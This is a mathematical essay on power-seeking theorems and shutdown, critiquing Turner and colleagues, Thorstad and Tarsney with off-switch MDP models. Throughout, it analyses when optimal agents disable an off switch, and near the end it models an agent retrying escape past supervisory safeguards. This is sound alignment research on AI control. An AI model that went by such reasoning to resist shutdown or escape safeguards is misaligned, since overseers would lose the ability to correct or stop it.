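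Turner and colleagues define the power of a state, roughly, as the average reward per step that an optimal agent can expect after leaving it, taken over many reward functions. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the off state has power 1/2, the expected value of one draw, and a right inner state has power 2/3, the expected maximum of two. Optimal agents do not always tend to choose the state with more power in this sense. An appendix describes a choice between an action that leads to a state with power 3/4 and one that leads to a state with power 2/3, where the first action is optimal with probability only 1/3. The conclusion about shutdown comes from counting optimal policies directly and does not depend on the definition of power.

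### What holds at every discount factor

Another of the paper's results, Proposition 6.9, holds for every discount factor γ. It compares two actions that lead to separate parts of the environment. Suppose that swapping pairs of states turns every visit distribution available after the first action into one available after the second, without moving any state outside the two parts. Then the second action is optimal for most reward functions. In the two-room environment, this applies to the choice between left and right. Swapping the two entrances and the corresponding inner states turns every plan for the left room into a plan for the right room, and the right room has an additional place to remain.

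The condition is much stricter than the one in Theorem 6.13 because it requires the two plans to match step by step. Theorem 6.13 uses recurrent state distributions, so the plans only have to match in where they end up. Turner and colleagues describe the step-by-step matches as "hard-to-satisfy environmental symmetries".

Shutdown usually fails the stricter test. An agent that accepts shutdown enters the off state on the next step and stays there. To match this, the agent would need some other state that it can enter on the next step and stay in. If reaching that state takes more than one step, no swap of states makes the two plans the same.

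A small example shows the effect on the count. The agent can accept immediate shutdown, or it can pass through k transit states in sequence and then go to any state in a region with two or more states where it can remain. Every state has reward 1 except one, which has reward 0. The orbit contains one reward function for each state that could have the 0.

If the 0 is on a transit state, an agent that shuts down receives 1 on every later step, while one that stays on receives 0 once and 1 on every other step. Shutdown is therefore strictly better at every γ between 0 and 1 in these k members of the orbit. If the 0 is on the off state, staying on is strictly better. If it is on a state in the final region, the agent settles in another state there and the two options tie. They also tie if the 0 is on the start state, which the agent visits either way.

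Under average reward, the k members that favoured shutdown become ties, because missing one reward changes the bias but not the gain. The bias is 0 for shutdown and −1 for staying on, so a Blackwell-optimal policy chooses shutdown in all k cases, as a discounting agent does.

The table gives the counts for an environment with seven states, including three transit states and a final region of two. The table also includes the opposite kind of reward function, with a single reward of 1 and 0 everywhere else.

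| Rewards | Criterion | Only shutdown optimal | Only staying on optimal | Both optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 everywhere except one 0 | Discounted (0 < γ < 1) or Blackwell | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 everywhere except one 0 | Average reward | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 0 everywhere except one 1 | Discounted (0 < γ < 1) or Blackwell | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 0 everywhere except one 1 | Average reward | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Transit states can shift the count in either direction. If the only unusual reward is a penalty, a longer route has more places to incur it, which favours shutdown; if it is a bonus, the extra places to collect it favour staying on. Neither effect matters under average reward. The "most" relation must hold in every orbit, so the penalty orbit alone shows that it fails for discounting agents in this environment.

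In his account of the theorem, Thorstad states that in the two-room environment, at any discount rate, going right is optimal for most reward functions compared with going left, and going left compared with shutting down. The first comparison follows from Proposition 6.9, but the second is wrong. Suppose every state gives a reward of 1 except one, which gives 0. If the 0 is on the left entrance or the left room's resting state, shutdown is optimal and going left is not. If it is on the off state, going left is optimal and shutdown is not. Both are optimal in the other five cases. So at every γ between 0 and 1, shutdown is better than going left in two cases and worse in one.

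Even going right does not always beat shutdown. With two zeros instead of one, there are 28 ways to place them. In 7 of these, shutdown is optimal and going right is not, while the reverse holds in 6. Under average reward, the balance is 7 to 1 in favour of going right, because a zero on the right entrance no longer matters.

The mistake probably comes from treating a room's entrance as a place where the agent can remain. It does little damage to Thorstad's criticism of the theorem, which would only be stronger if the theorem were weaker. Thorstad knows that the original paper's conclusion about shutdown comes from Corollary 6.14, and omits the corollary to keep the mathematics simple. But this omission also removes the restriction to average reward, so a reader could think the theorem covers agents with any discount rate.

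### When the result carries over to discount factors near 1

In parts of their paper, Turner and colleagues state Theorem 6.13 for Blackwell-optimal policies. The example with transit states is a counterexample to that version, because Blackwell-optimal policies accept shutdown in three members of the orbit and avoid it in one. Turner (2022) states in the doctoral dissertation *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that the theorem covers average-optimal policies but not Blackwell-optimal ones, so it does not apply in general to γ near 1.

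The dissertation then shows that the exceptions have probability 0 if the reward function is drawn from a continuous distribution. Two different recurrent state distributions d and d′ have the same gain only if the sum of (d(x) − d′(x))R(x) over all states is 0. If we treat a reward function as a point in a space with one dimension per state, the points that satisfy this equation form a flat surface with no volume. There are finitely many pairs of distributions, so all these surfaces together also have no volume, and therefore probability 0.

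Without a tie, only one recurrent state distribution has the highest gain. A Blackwell-optimal policy is also average-optimal, as Grand-Clément and Petrik note, so it must lead to that distribution. Turner concludes that if the reward distribution is continuous, any given set of long-run outcomes is equally likely to be optimal under either criterion. For almost every reward function, the two criteria also agree on every member of its orbit, because the orbit comes from finitely many permutations and each preserves volume.

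For continuous distributions, the tendency to avoid shutdown therefore extends to γ close enough to 1. In the example with transit states, we can work out exactly how it grows. Let all rewards be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, with k transit states and two states in the final region. After rescaling, staying on is worth a weighted average of the transit rewards and the better of the two final rewards, with a weight of γᵏ on the latter. Its expected value is

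(1 − γᵏ) · 1/2 + γᵏ · 2/3 = 1/2 + γᵏ/6.

On the same scale, shutdown is worth a single uniform draw, so it is optimal with probability

1/2 − γᵏ/6.

This is about 1/2 when γ is near 0 and falls to 1/3, the average-reward figure, as γ approaches 1. With ten transit states it is 44% at γ = 0.9 and 35% at γ = 0.99. Shutdown is optimal less than half the time at every γ above 0. Reward functions that favor shutdown outnumber those that favor avoiding it by k to 1 in the orbit with a single 0, but that orbit has probability 0 under a uniform distribution.

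How close γ must be to 1 depends on the reward function. Suppose the first of three transit states gives a reward of 0, while the other two and the off state give 1. The better of the two final states gives 1 + δ. Staying on has the higher gain for any δ above 0, so the average-reward and Blackwell criteria both favor it. A discounting agent stays on only if γ³δ exceeds 1 − γ, which requires γ above about 0.990 for δ = 0.01 and above about 0.999 for δ = 0.001. The agent has to look about 1/δ steps ahead, because an advantage of δ per step takes that long to make up for the one missed reward. At any fixed γ below 1, the agent therefore prefers shutdown when δ is small enough, just as it does when δ is 0.

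Exact ties are also common in practice, though they have probability 0 under a continuous distribution. A designer who gives 1 for winning a game and 0 for everything else has chosen a reward function with many equal values, as has one who gives 1 for each step of work. Turner's example of disagreement between the two criteria uses a reward of 1 on one state and 0 elsewhere, with a choice between two actions, one of which leads past more states. For most placements of the reward, a Blackwell-optimal policy must take the action that leads past more states, although the other action is also average-optimal for most placements.

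There is a further complication in moving from one discount factor to another. Turner and colleagues prove that a change in γ can always be offset by a change in the reward function. Let V(s) be the optimal value of state s for some reward function at discount factor γ. For any other discount factor γ′ between 0 and 1, define the new reward function

R′(s) = V(s) − γ′ · max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summed over next states s′.

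The new reward function has the same optimal values and policies at γ′ as the old one had at γ. An observer who sees an agent avoid shutdown therefore learns nothing about its discount factor without knowing something about its reward function. Comparing criteria is meaningful only when the reward function, or a distribution over reward functions, stays fixed.

### Dreamland and the counting of states

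Thorstad's first relevant objection is that the count depends on how many states the model contains, and a designer can change that number. A designer could replace the single off state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave but can move around in freely. Each state corresponds to something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room. The theorem then implies that going to Dreamland is optimal for most reward functions. This holds at every discount factor, because one Dreamland state can serve as the copy of a room's entrance.

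Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If the conclusion is right, designers can remove the danger by telling agents about Dreamland. But the conclusion may be wrong because a sophisticated agent would regard all the Dreamland states as much the same. In that case, the number of states is a poor guide to what agents do, and the argument that they avoid a single off state also fails.

The first option helps little once we fix a reward function. If we replace the off state in the running example with a thousand Dreamland states that all give a reward of 0, the gain from leaving the switch alone is still 0 and the gain from disabling it is still 1, so the agent disables it. Dreamland attracts an agent only if the agent's reward function assigns different rewards to different Dreamland states.

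The second option is more serious, but one reply draws on another part of Turner's dissertation, which considers utility functions that depend on an outcome's features rather than its identity. An agent that cares only about features compares the sets of features it can obtain, so we should look for copies among those sets. If every Dreamland state has the same features as the off state, they count only once in total. With independent, continuous rewards and two other places to settle, a Dreamland of 98 states contains the best state with probability 98%. If those 98 states must all have the same reward, the probability is 1/3, the same as for a single off state.

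The reply saves the counting argument, but anyone using the argument now has to say which features the reward depends on and whether staying on offers a wider range of them. A wider range is plausible for an agent that could do many kinds of work, but that is a claim about the agent and its task, which the theorem doesn't establish. Theorem 6.13 remains true of any model that meets its conditions, but Dreamland shows that the number of states in a model is partly the modeller's choice.

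### What permuted rewards tell us about an actual agent

Thorstad's other objection would apply even if everyone agreed on the states. An agent maximises its own reward function, not the others in its orbit. The agent whose off state has a reward of 3 will go there regardless of the 1,210 permutations under which it would have stayed on. The count would matter if the agent could easily have had one of those other reward functions, but Thorstad sees no reason to assume this. A person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 did not avoid the reverse values just by luck. Adding blackmail and murder to the person's options increases the number of permutations under which a crime is the best option, but it doesn't make a crime more likely.

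Turner and colleagues concede part of this. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so we have more information than the orbit alone. They add that it may still be hard to find the members of an orbit that don't reward harmful power-seeking. The disagreement is then about how reliably designers can choose from this small subset, which the theorem does not address.

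In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) gives permutations a more definite role, in a partial reply to Thorstad's objections in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. On this view, treating all permutations as equally likely expresses ignorance of an agent's final goals. If we know nothing about which outcomes the agent prefers, we have no grounds for giving one outcome a better chance of high utility than another. The count then gives a probability of 1,210/1,680, or 72%, that only staying on is optimal for a randomly chosen member of the orbit above.

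How much that figure matters depends on how little we know about the reward function that training produces. Suppose that training produces the intended, shutdown-accepting reward function with probability 90%, and otherwise a random member of its orbit. The chance that the agent must avoid shutdown to behave optimally is then about 7%. If the probability were 50%, the chance would be 36%. Thorstad expects advanced systems to learn values well enough to make large errors unlikely, while Turner expects most of the goals such systems might have to conflict with ours. The permutation argument cannot settle this disagreement, because it applies only when training misses the intended reward function and we know nothing more about the result.

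Tarsney's framework also avoids the difficulty with transit states. It uses finite decision trees in which only final outcomes have utility, and it has no discount factor. This resembles average reward, where only the place the agent settles counts. Tarsney concludes that the claim that power is useful for most goals has some truth but may have little predictive value. Without information about an agent's goals, we cannot rank many pairs of options by power. The claim is more useful for prediction when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, since an option that puts almost every outcome within reach is good for almost any goal.

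## An off switch that can be delayed but never removed

Suppose disabling the switch makes shutdown rarer but still possible, so that the residual hazard q is above 0. This is more realistic, since hardware fails and operators who find one switch disabled may cut the power instead. Under every policy, the agent now reaches the off state with probability 1 and collects no reward afterwards. Every policy therefore has a gain of 0 and is average-optimal. The criterion no longer predicts whether the agent will disable the switch, even if q is only 0.000000001, whereas at q = 0 it predicted that the agent would do so however large a finite reward it had to give up.

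Any other action would tie as well. For example, a third action that left the agent idle for a reward of 0 would also be average-optimal. Reassigning the rewards doesn't break the tie, because the off state is now the only recurrent class and every policy's gain equals that state's reward. Corollary 6.14 no longer applies, because it requires somewhere other than the off state for the agent to settle.

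It would be strange for an agent's behaviour to depend on whether q is exactly zero, and under the stricter criteria on Veinott's ladder it mostly doesn't.

### Counting the steps before shutdown

With a gain of 0 and an off state that pays 0, the bias is simply the expected total reward before shutdown:

h(leave) = 1/p,

h(disable) = −c + 1/q.

A bias-optimal agent disables the switch if 1/q − 1/p exceeds c, meaning that the extra steps of work it can expect are worth more than the reward it gives up. With p = 0.01 and c = 10, 1/q must be above 110, so q must be below about 0.0091. This agent would therefore give up ten steps' reward for any reduction in the hazard of more than about 9%.

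We get the same numbers if we delete the off state and let the probabilities of moving between the remaining states add up to less than 1. The shortfall is the chance of stopping. An agent that leaves the switch alone then stays in the working state with probability 0.99, and its total is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Miller and Veinott's early results covered processes of this kind, according to *Normalized Markov Decision Chains I; Sensitive Discount Optimality*, which extended them to a wider class of matrices.

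The bias can also be defined without a discount factor. In *An Optimality Condition for Discrete Dynamic Programming with no Discounting*, Denardo and Miller (1968) studied a criterion of Veinott's that takes the expected total over each finite horizon, averages those totals over longer and longer horizons, and maximises the limit. They proved that some stationary policy is always optimal for it. Sladký later showed that the whole ladder of criteria can be built from averages instead of discounting, and that the two versions are equivalent.

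For a discounting agent, leaving the switch alone is still worth 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)), but disabling it is now worth

V(disable) = −c + γ/(1 − γ(1 − q)).

The table gives the discount factor γ* above which the agent disables the switch at a cost of 10, and the largest cost it would accept at γ = 0.99. The last column gives the largest cost an undiscounted agent would accept.

| Residual hazard q | γ* at c = 10 | 1/(1 − γ*) | Largest cost at γ = 0.99 | Largest cost, undiscounted |
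|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.975 | 40 | 48.7 | No limit |
| 0.001 | 0.977 | 43 | 39.8 | 900 |
| 0.005 | 0.986 | 71 | 16.0 | 100 |
| 0.009 | 0.9995 | 2,045 | 2.1 | 11.1 |
| 1/110 | None | – | 1.9 | 10 |

As q falls towards 0, the last column grows without limit, so the average-reward prediction at q = 0 is the limit of what the bias predicts for very small q. The average-reward criterion doesn't fit this pattern at small positive q, where it makes no prediction.

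The last column is also useful to a designer. At q = 0, a sufficiently patient agent will accept any given penalty. With a residual hazard between 0 and p, the largest penalty an agent will accept still rises with γ but never exceeds 1/q − 1/p, so a penalty of that size deters every agent, however patient. If a back-up that the agent cannot reach shuts it down once in 200 steps on average, a penalty of 100 is enough. The necessary penalty becomes much larger if the back-up rarely fires, reaching 999,900 at q = 0.000001.

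### A tie at 110 steps

At q = 1/110 both policies have a bias of exactly 100, and the agent needs a further criterion to choose between them. The expansion of the discounted value around γ = 1 continues past the gain and the bias:

V(γ) = g/(1 − γ) + h + h₁(1 − γ) + h₂(1 − γ)² + …

Veinott's criteria compare these coefficients in order, and the first one in which two policies differ decides between them.

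When shutdown is certain and the off state pays 0, the later coefficients have a simple meaning. The weight on a reward t steps away is γᵗ, which equals 1 − t(1 − γ) + ½t(t − 1)(1 − γ)² − …, so

h₁ = −E[ 0·r(0) + 1·r(1) + 2·r(2) + … ].

h₁ is the sum of each reward multiplied by its delay, with the sign changed. If two policies have the same total reward, the one that collects it earlier has the higher h₁.

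When each reward is multiplied by its step number, the rewards sum to (1 − p)/p² = 9,900 for the agent that leaves the switch alone and 1/q² = 12,100 for the agent that disables it. The penalty of 10 for disabling drops out because it falls at step 0. These sums are the slopes of the two value curves at γ = 1. As γ falls slightly below 1, the value of leaving the switch alone drops by about 9,900(1 − γ) and the value of disabling it by about 12,100(1 − γ), so leaving it alone is worth more. At γ = 0.999, leaving it alone is worth 91.0 and disabling it is worth 89.1. Leaving the switch alone is the Blackwell-optimal policy, and here it is also the only optimal policy at every discount factor below 1.

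The result doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Whenever 1/q = 1/p + c, the difference between the slopes is

1/q² − (1 − p)/p² = 2c/p + c² + 1/p,

which is positive for every c of 0 or more. Disabling means paying first and working later, so an agent that is otherwise indifferent will leave the switch alone if it has even a trace of impatience.

Larger models may need coefficients beyond h₁. But Allamigeon and colleagues show that if nothing is random and the rewards are integers of bounded size, the number of coefficients needed grows only like the square root of the number of states.

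### Why the optimal policy stops changing

A Blackwell-optimal policy exists only if the two value curves don't keep crossing as γ approaches 1. In the off-switch example we can check this directly. Setting the two values equal, writing x = 1 − γ and clearing fractions gives

(1 − p)(1 + c(1 − q))x² + (c(p + q − 2pq) + 2p − q)x − (p − q − cpq) = 0.

The equation is quadratic, so the curves cross at most twice. With p = 0.01 and c = 10, its first two coefficients are positive for every q. It then has one positive solution if p − q − cpq > 0, which is equivalent to the earlier condition 1/q − 1/p > c, and no positive solution otherwise.

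The general proof, sketched earlier, uses the same two facts, that each comparison comes down to a polynomial and that a finite model has finitely many policies to compare. It also gives a result beyond Blackwell's original statement, which Grand-Clément and colleagues credit to Smallwood. The whole range of discount factors splits into finitely many intervals, and the set of optimal policies is constant inside each. Grand-Clément and Petrik add that all Blackwell-optimal policies have the same value at every discount factor, including low ones. Their values must agree near 1, and because each value is a ratio of polynomials in the discount factor, values that agree on an interval agree everywhere. Two Blackwell-optimal policies in the same model therefore can't differ, in expectation, in how much the agent gives up or when.

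Both facts can fail if the agent doesn't maximise expected reward. For an agent that plans for the worst case among many possible transition probabilities, the value is a minimum over infinitely many curves, and two such minima can keep crossing. *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) cites a result that excludes this if there is only one recurrent class and only one average-optimal policy. A switch with a residual hazard meets the first condition but not the second, since every policy is average-optimal. However, the minima can't keep crossing if the agent knows only that each hazard lies in some interval, because the worst case is then always at an endpoint, which leaves finitely many curves.

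Risk aversion causes a different problem. Suppose an agent values an uncertain total S at −(1/a) ln E[e^(−aS)], a standard formula in which a larger a means more risk aversion. Without discounting, an agent with a = 0.01 disables the switch only if q is below 0.0083, and one with a = 0.1 only if q is below 0.0035. The more risk-averse agent is less inclined to protect itself because the loss from disabling the switch is certain, while most of the benefit comes from a few very long runs.

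Pitera and Stettner (2026) explain in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* that, with discounting, such an agent's effective risk aversion at step t is aγᵗ, so it becomes less cautious over time and its optimal policy is usually not stationary. For example, if a = 0.1, q = 0.005 and γ is very close to 1, the agent leaves the switch alone at first, but disables it if it is still running when its effective risk aversion has fallen to 0.05. Pitera and Stettner describe a weaker version of Blackwell's theorem for these agents: the rule the agent uses at any given step would, if it used that rule forever, be optimal for the risk-sensitive average once γ is close enough to 1. They state this result for models in which the agent can move from any state to any other in one step, so it does not cover models with an off state.

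### How near to 1 the threshold can be

In the off-switch example, the Blackwell threshold is γ* whenever the agent would disable the switch as γ approaches 1. In the table, the threshold rises from 0.975 to 0.9995 as q rises from 0 to 0.009. It is about 0.999995 at q = 0.00909 and approaches 1 as q approaches 1/110 from below. At q = 1/110 it drops to 0, because leaving the switch alone is then optimal at every γ. So even with three states and one decision, no single discount factor below 1 exceeds the threshold for every q.

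Grand-Clément and Petrik make the same point with a two-state example. The agent can stay for a reward of 0, or take a reward of −1 to move to an absorbing state that then gives ε per step. Moving is better exactly when γ exceeds 1/(1 + ε), and this threshold approaches 1 as ε shrinks. Any general bound on the threshold must therefore depend on how finely the rewards and probabilities are specified.

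They wanted such a bound because the existing methods for finding Blackwell-optimal policies were so complicated that they knew of no implementation. Most recent methods for average reward assumed a convenient structure, such as a single recurrent class, that can be hard to verify. Discounted problems, by contrast, have simple and well-understood algorithms. If we know a number below 1 that is certainly above the threshold, we can solve the discounted problem with that number as the discount factor, and the solution will be both Blackwell-optimal and average-optimal, whatever the structure of the model. Algorithms that step through time become very slow at such a discount factor, but linear programming doesn't, because its running time depends on the number of digits needed to write γ.

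The bound comes from a fact about polynomials with whole-number coefficients. At q = 0.009 the quadratic above becomes

108,009x² + 1,992x − 1 = 0.

The constant term is a nonzero integer, so its absolute value is at least 1. If x were below 1/(2 × 108,009), the other terms would be too small to cancel it. No solution can therefore be closer to 0 than about 1/216,000, so the ranking of the two policies can't change at any γ within that distance of 1. The actual solution is about 1/2,045.

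In a larger model the coefficients are larger and the bound is weaker. Allamigeon and colleagues keep them small in two ways. They compare only policies that differ in a single state, which is enough because any policy that isn't optimal can be improved by changing its action in one state. They also use the interest rate (1 − γ)/γ as the variable instead of γ. For k states, rewards that are whole numbers no larger than W in size, and transition probabilities with common denominator M, they prove that at the threshold

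γ/(1 − γ) ≤ 4 · W · M^(k − 1) · C(k + 1, ⌊(k + 1)/2⌋),

where C is the binomial coefficient. In the off-switch example with q = 0.009, we have k = 3, W = 10 and M = 1,000, so the right-hand side is 240 million, while the true figure is about 2,044. The guarantee is very cautious here, but it is far better than the first one. In Grand-Clément and Petrik's bound the exponent grew with the square of the number of states, and here it grows in proportion to it. The paper also repairs part of *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games*, which relied on a published theorem that had left out a necessary condition.

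The caution is partly justified, because some models have extreme thresholds. Allamigeon and colleagues review two earlier constructions. Boros and co-authors (2013) found models with randomness at only one point in which 1/(1 − γ) must be roughly of order 2^(k/3) for about k states, with rewards that grow as a power of k. Mukherjee and Kalyanakrishnan (2025) reached the same order with k + 7 states and only rewards of 0 and 1. Extreme thresholds therefore require neither widespread randomness nor very large rewards.

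Their own construction is simpler and more extreme, and it can easily be read as an off-switch problem, although it isn't about off switches. An agent receives a reward of 0 per step while it stays under supervision. It can accept a reward of −1 to start an escape attempt, which requires getting past k − 1 safeguards in a row. It gets past each with probability 1/M. If it fails at any of them, it returns to the start and can try again. Once it has passed them all, it receives a reward of 1 per step forever.

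An attempt succeeds with probability 1/M^(k − 1), so it is worth making only if γ/(1 − γ) exceeds about M^(k − 1). With 20 safeguards that each let the agent through half the time, γ must be above about 0.999999, so an agent with γ = 0.999 never tries. An average-reward or Blackwell-optimal agent keeps trying until it succeeds, and it eventually succeeds with probability 1. With 54 such safeguards, the threshold is so close to 1 that no double-precision number lies between them.

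This model has k states, so for M = 2 the threshold on 1/(1 − γ) grows like 2^(k − 1), much faster than 2^(k/3). The threshold depends on M in the same way as the upper bound. They differ essentially by the binomial coefficient, and Allamigeon and colleagues leave this gap as an open problem.

Without randomness, the thresholds are less extreme and the choice of which criterion to match matters more. Guaranteeing average-optimality never requires 1/(1 − γ) to exceed 8Wk³, a bound that Allamigeon and colleagues attribute to Zwick and Paterson, while guaranteeing Blackwell optimality may require it to grow faster than any power of k. But the off switch in the running example fires at random, so the exponential cases apply.

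### Claims about discount factors close enough to 1

Results about shutdown often hold "for γ close enough to 1". In a finite model, such a result can be true without covering any agent that someone would build. At q = 0.009, the Blackwell-optimal policy disables the switch, but an agent with γ = 0.999 leaves it alone. Someone who treated that agent as nearly undiscounted and applied the Blackwell criterion would mispredict its behaviour.

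The claim also applies to only one model at a time. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which uses discounting to shorten the reasoning of language models, explains that a single discount factor can be close enough to 1 for every task in a finite collection, because each task has its own threshold below 1 and the largest of these is also below 1. The argument doesn't extend to infinite collections. For example, any γ above about 0.9995 works if q can be 0.001, 0.005 or 0.009, but no single γ works for every q below 1/110.

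The difference matters very little when the threshold is high because of a near tie. At q = 0.009, disabling the switch raises the expected total only from 100 to 101.1, and an agent that learned its policy by trial and error would probably not detect the difference. A prediction that depends on the third significant digit of q is also not very useful.

With the safeguards, however, the agent that never tries to escape has a gain of 0 when it could have had a gain of 1. The threshold is high because the reward is so hard to reach. I think these cases matter more for shutdown, since a designer who adds independent safeguards is deliberately making escape remote. Each new safeguard multiplies the patience a discounting agent needs by M, but safeguards that an agent can retry without risk only delay its escape if it truly maximises average reward.

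Anyone who makes a claim about γ near 1 should therefore give a number, or at least state the longest delay between loss and gain in the model. The worst-case bounds help little because, for a model of realistic size, they give discount factors so close to 1 that writing 1 − γ as a power of ten takes an exponent with many digits. Solving the model at the agent's own discount factor is usually easier than proving that it exceeds the threshold.

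### When there are infinitely many states

The existence proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and Grand-Clément and Petrik warn that a Blackwell-optimal policy may not exist otherwise. Just letting the hazard depend on how long the agent has been running is enough to make the model infinite.

*Average-Cost Optimality Results for Borel-Space Markov Decision Processes with Universally Measurable Policies* (2021) discusses a textbook chain with levels k = 1, 2, 3, … and an absorbing state. From level k, the process moves to the absorbing state with probability β_k and otherwise goes up to level k + 1. We treat the absorbing state as the off state and assume that the agent starts at level 1 and earns 1 per step until it is shut off. No level is visited twice, so the off state is the only recurrent state, as it is in the three-state model when q is above 0.

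If β_k = 1/(k + 1)², though, the hazard is positive at every step but shrinks so quickly that the agent has a 50% chance of never reaching shutdown. The gain is then 1/2.

If β_k = 1/(k + 1), shutdown is certain, but the expected time until it happens is infinite. The gain is 0, the bias is infinite, and the discounted value is −ln(1 − γ)/γ, which is 4.7 at γ = 0.99 and 9.2 at γ = 0.9999. The ladder can't be applied here because a logarithm doesn't fit the expansion into a gain term, a bias term and smaller terms. Suppose the agent in the running example could give up 10 units of reward to enter this chain instead of the disabled state. A Blackwell-optimal agent would do so. But the value of this choice, −10 − ln(1 − γ), exceeds the 100 from leaving the switch alone only when 1 − γ is below e^(−110), or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸.

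In that example, the optimal policy stops changing once γ is close enough to 1. It never stops changing if the agent can keep lowering its hazard. Suppose a disabled agent with q = 0.005 can halve its hazard as many times as it likes, and each halving gives a reward of −10 and takes one step it could have spent working. The optimal number of halvings before starting work is 1 at γ = 0.99, 8 at γ = 0.999 and 15 at γ = 0.9999. This number keeps rising as γ approaches 1, so no single policy is optimal for all discount factors above some point. Without discounting, halving once more before starting work is always better than starting immediately, but an agent that followed this reasoning at every step would lose 10 per step forever and never do any work.

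The average-reward criterion no longer treats all policies alike either. Suppose the agent works for one step after the first halving of the hazard, two after the second, three after the third, and so on. Its hazards over the whole run add up to 0.01, so it has about a 99% chance of never being shut off, and its gain is about 0.99. The agent has to count its steps to do this. Under a stationary deterministic policy, it either stops halving the hazard at some level and is eventually shut down, or never works at all. Securing itself further before it starts work can bring the gain arbitrarily close to 1, but never to 1, so no policy is average-optimal.

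Extra conditions can restore much of the finite theory. In *Regenerative Markov decision models*, Hordijk proved that sensitive discount-optimal policies exist in models with countably many states if a condition guarantees that the process returns to some fixed state. He also showed that discount-optimal decision rules become bias-optimal in the limit as γ approaches 1. *Sensitive Optimality Criteria in Countable State Dynamic Programming* derives the expansion around γ = 1 under a Liapunov-type condition, which, roughly, limits how much reward can build up before the process returns. For an off switch, the natural condition of this kind is a minimum hazard that applies in every state, whatever the agent does. With a minimum of 0.001, the expected number of steps of work is at most 1,000 under any policy, however many states the model has. If the agent can push its hazard towards zero, there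 may be no limit on what it will give up to do so, even though no action removes the switch.

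## An agent that knows its last step

Suppose the agent in the running example knows how many steps its run will last. It doesn't discount, and a disabled switch never fires (q = 0). Backward induction starts from the last step, where leaving the switch alone gives 1 and disabling it gives −10, so the agent leaves it alone. With two steps left, leaving it alone is worth 1 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99 and disabling it is worth −10 + 1 = −9. For as long as leaving the switch alone remains the better choice, the values with n steps left are

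V(leave, n) = 1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ = 100(1 − 0.99ⁿ),

V(disable, n) = −10 + (n − 1) = n − 11.

With 51 steps left, leaving the switch alone is worth 40.1 and disabling it is worth 40. With 52 steps left, the values are 40.7 and 41, so the agent disables it. With n steps left, where n is more than 52, the agent could also wait one step before disabling the switch, but that is worth 1 + 0.99(n − 12), which is less than the n − 11 from disabling it immediately. The agent therefore disables the switch immediately if at least 52 steps remain, and otherwise leaves it alone for the rest of the run.

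An agent that starts with 1,000 steps disables the switch at its first opportunity. An observer would see the compliant part of this policy only if the run were short or something kept the agent away from the switch early on. If the agent cannot reach the switch during the first 949 steps, it leaves the switch alone for the last 51.

The 52-step threshold for disabling the switch depends on the cost and the hazard. It falls to 15 steps at a cost of 0 and rises to 1,101 at a cost of 1,000. If the switch fires with probability 0.001 per step instead of 0.01, the threshold rises to 153. If the switch is certain to fire at the end of the current step, the threshold falls to 13.

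The agent may also be unsure when its run will end. *Markov Decision Processes with Random Horizon* (1996) covers this case, and backward induction still works if the run has a maximum length. Suppose the run is equally likely to last any number of steps from 1 to 100, an average of 50.5. Disabling the switch at the start is worth 39.5 and leaving it alone is worth 37.2, so the agent disables it, although it would not if it knew the run would last exactly 50 or 51 steps. The possible long runs outweigh the short ones because the benefit of disabling grows more than proportionally with the run's length.

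### Fixed deadlines and moving ones

The other criteria give stationary policies, meaning policies that don't depend on time. A discounting agent with γ = 0.99, an average-reward agent and a Blackwell-optimal agent all disable a working switch whenever they can. An agent with a known last step has to keep track of how many steps remain, so it matters whether agents can observe their time limits in training.

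Many practical controllers plan over a finite horizon without having a last step. *Illustrated review of convergence conditions of the value iteration algorithm* (Della Vecchia, Di Marco and Jean-Marie, 2011) describes the rolling-horizon procedure, also known as model predictive control. The agent solves an n-step problem from its current state, takes only the first action, observes the next state, and solves a new n-step problem. It therefore always acts as though n steps remain, and its policy is stationary.

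In the running example, an agent with a rolling horizon of 51 steps never disables the switch, however long it runs. Over 1,000 steps, its expected total is just under 100, whereas disabling the switch at the start would have given it 989. An agent with a rolling horizon of 52 steps disables the switch whenever it can, even on the last step of its run, where doing so loses it 11. Neither behaves like an agent with a fixed deadline, which would disable the switch early in the run and leave it alone near the end.

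### Turnpike theorems

If a run is long enough, the best first action is often the same as in the infinite problem. Results like this are called turnpike theorems. *The turnpike theorems for Markov games* (2012) explains the name by comparing an optimal path to a highway that the agent joins early, follows for most of the journey and leaves near the end.

Shapiro proved a version of the turnpike theorem for discounted Markov decision processes in *Turnpike Planning Horizons for a Markovian Decision Model* (1968). *Turnpikes and Random Walk* (Piunovskiy, 2021) gives a short proof. Let Δ be the smallest amount by which a suboptimal action falls short of the best one in the infinite-horizon problem. Δ is positive because there are finitely many states and actions. As the horizon grows, the finite-horizon values converge to the infinite-horizon ones. Once they are all within Δ/2 of those values,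 the errors are too small to make a suboptimal action look best.

In the running example with γ = 0.99, the agent's first action is to disable the switch whenever at least 64 steps remain. This minimum rises to 95 steps at γ = 0.98 and 202 at γ = 0.975. It grows without limit as γ falls towards γ* ≈ 0.9747, where the two options are equally good in the infinite problem and so Δ shrinks to 0. *Uniform Turnpike Theorems for Finite Markov Decision Processes* shows that nearly every finite model has discount factors near which the minimum grows without limit.

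Without discounting, the total reward from a disabled switch grows without limit, but the decision still settles at 52 steps, sooner than at γ = 0.99. *Discounting, Ergodicity and Convergence for Markov Decision Processes* explains that how quickly optimal policies settle depends on differences between state values. These differences can converge even when the totals do not.

Piunovskiy also proves that, without discounting, the early decisions in a long run must be average-optimal if one additional step becomes worth the same amount from every starting state as the horizon grows. The running example fails this condition, because an additional step is worth 1 to an agent with a disabled switch and 0 to an agent that is off. The agent's first action still settles on one choice as the horizon grows, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

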